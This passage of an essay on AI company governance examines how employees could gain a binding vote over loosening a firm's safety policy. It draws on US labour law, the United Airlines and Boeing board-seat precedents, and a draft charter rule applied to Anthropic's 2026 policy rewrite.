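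A union agreement could give staff a right of consent without changing the company's shares. Max Belasco, an IT worker at the University of California, reports that his union's contract already lets it bargain over the deployment of AI (Belasco (2026), in *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America*). The university is a public employer, so it falls under state labour law, not the federal law that covers AI companies.

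*Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (Connecticut Public, 2026) reports that two unions say Yale broke its agreement with them on technological change by introducing a $150 million AI tool without giving 90 days' notice. If the unions are right, staff had a clear contractual right to notice and still had to complain after the tool was introduced. That right is also much weaker than a right to refuse the change.

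### The limits of federal labour law

Private employers must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, but they generally don't have to bargain over what they make. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy traces this limit to two Supreme Court cases, *Fibreboard* and *First National Maintenance*. Under the second, an employer does not normally have to bargain over a decision about the scope and direction of its business, even if the decision directly affects workers. It has to bargain only over the decision's effects.

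If an AI company loosened its policy to release a model, a union could therefore demand talks about resulting job losses or heavier workloads, but probably not about the release. The company could choose to bargain over the policy, but once the agreement expired, the company would probably be free to drop the clause, because the law had never required it to bargain over that subject. The Center wants Congress to require companies to bargain over decisions about their basic direction.

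A company that set up its own staff council would face a different restriction, Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act, which forbids employers to dominate or finance a labour organisation. Congress wanted to stop companies from creating unions they controlled in order to keep out independent ones. The act defines "labour organisation" broadly enough to cover many staff committees that deal with management over pay, grievances or working conditions. In the *Electromation* case in 1992, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against a manufacturer that had set up joint committees to discuss subjects such as absenteeism and pay.

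A council that dealt only with which models to release might escape the ban, because release decisions are not obviously working conditions. But Astral Codex Ten points out that many safety issues are also workplace issues, such as whistleblower protections and safety team staffing. This overlap creates a legal risk for a council run by the company.

Giving the council real power could reduce that risk. In a 2001 case about the can maker Crown Cork & Seal, the labour board allowed committees that made decisions themselves, because they were exercising management's authority rather than negotiating with management. A binding ballot may therefore be legally safer than an advisory council that sends proposals to executives.

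Employees who gain too much power under a consent rule could lose their federal right to unionise. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that professors at Yeshiva University had so much control over academic policy that they counted as managers, who do not have that right. A few researchers with the final say over releases might also count as managers. This seems less likely for thousands of employees who each have one vote.

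Andrias writes that even where the law favours employees, companies can delay recognising a union for months or years, and that the penalties for illegally firing organisers are almost nonexistent.

### United Airlines and Boeing

American employees have won board seats before, usually when their company needed something from them. In 1994 United Airlines needed lower labour costs. Its pilots, machinists and some non-union staff gave up nearly $5 billion in pay and benefits over several years in return for 55% of the company's stock and three of its 12 board seats. The pilots' and machinists' unions each chose one director, and salaried staff had the third seat. The flight attendants' union stayed out of the deal.

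The three employee directors could not outvote the other nine, but the unions had a lot of influence over who ran United. Their opposition helped stop its president, John Edwardson, from becoming chief executive in 1998, and helped force out the chief executive, James Goodwin, in 2001. Employee ownership did not end disputes over pay. In the summer of 2000, pilots negotiating a new contract refused overtime, and the airline cancelled thousands of flights.

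United filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, and the employees' remaining stock became almost worthless. The attacks of September 2001 had hurt the whole industry, so the bankruptcy is not a fair test of employee ownership. The union board seats outlasted that ownership. United's later charter gave the pilots' and machinists' unions one special share each, with the right to elect one director. An AI company could do the same, but it would have to attach a right of consent to the share, since one director cannot block a board decision alone.

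In 2024, the union representing about 33,000 Boeing machinists said it would seek a board seat in contract talks. A seat would have given workers less power than a staff-consent rule, but the union did not get one. Two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and a panel had blown off another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Union leaders argued that the people who built the aircraft could help Boeing restore its standards. Workers have rarely sought a board seat partly to protect their company's customers, as the machinists did.

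The machinists went on strike in September and returned in November, after 59% of those voting approved a contract with raises of 38% over four years. Boeing also promised to build its next new airliner in the Seattle area if it launched one during the contract. The agreement did not include a board seat. The union had shut down most of Boeing's airliner production for more than seven weeks, and it used that leverage to win pay and future work. It had little legal support for demanding the seat, because under federal law a union can't refuse to sign a contract over a subject on which bargaining isn't compulsory.

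AI researchers are harder to replace than machinists and have less need of a pay rise, so they might press a demand like this for longer. But Astral Codex Ten notes that a company may hire replacements during a strike and keep them afterwards, which will matter more if AI can do the strikers' work.

### A draft rule

A company could put the following rule in its charter and give an employee trust a special share to protect it:

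> A change to the safety policy, including a waiver or a new definition, needs employees' consent if it would let the company do anything that the policy now forbids or makes conditional. Employees vote on that change alone, by secret ballot, at least 14 days after the board publishes it with a report from elected delegates who have seen the unredacted evidence. The change passes if yes votes outnumber no votes and come from at least a third of the non-executive staff employed on the publication date. Within seven days of publication, an arbiter chosen jointly by the board and the delegates decides whether a change needs consent. If there is doubt, it does. The board may suspend a safeguard without a ballot for up to 14 days a year to prevent serious harm, but not to release a model to the public. Any change to this rule needs the same consent.

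The delegates would advise voters and not negotiate with executives, which should reduce the risk under section 8(a)(2).

The arbiter could easily have decided that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite needed a ballot, because it let the company continue in some cases where the old policy required a pause.

Anthropic would have had to publish the change by 10 February for it to take effect on the 24th. The delay would have done little harm, because no particular release depended on the new policy. With 5,300 employees, the number Anthropic had that September, at least 1,767 would have had to vote yes. Staff might well have approved the change, since many apparently accepted the argument that Anthropic had to keep up with less careful rivals.

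Executives could have introduced the new Risk Reports without a ballot, so staff would not have had to accept a weaker pause commitment to get them. But the draft would not have required executives to introduce the reports if staff rejected the weaker commitment. Executives could have told employees before the vote that they would publish the reports only if the weaker commitment passed, which would have informally tied the two changes together again.

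The draft is weaker on the safeguards for the highest risk levels because the old policy had left those safeguards undefined. If executives had defined them in a way that was easy to meet, instead of dropping the promise to pause, the arbiter would have had no earlier definition for comparison. The new definition would probably still have gone to a vote, because the draft tells the arbiter to treat doubtful cases as needing consent.

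The rule would also have required employees to approve a later change unrelated to releasing models, in which Anthropic narrowed its guarantee of staff access to unredacted Risk Reports.
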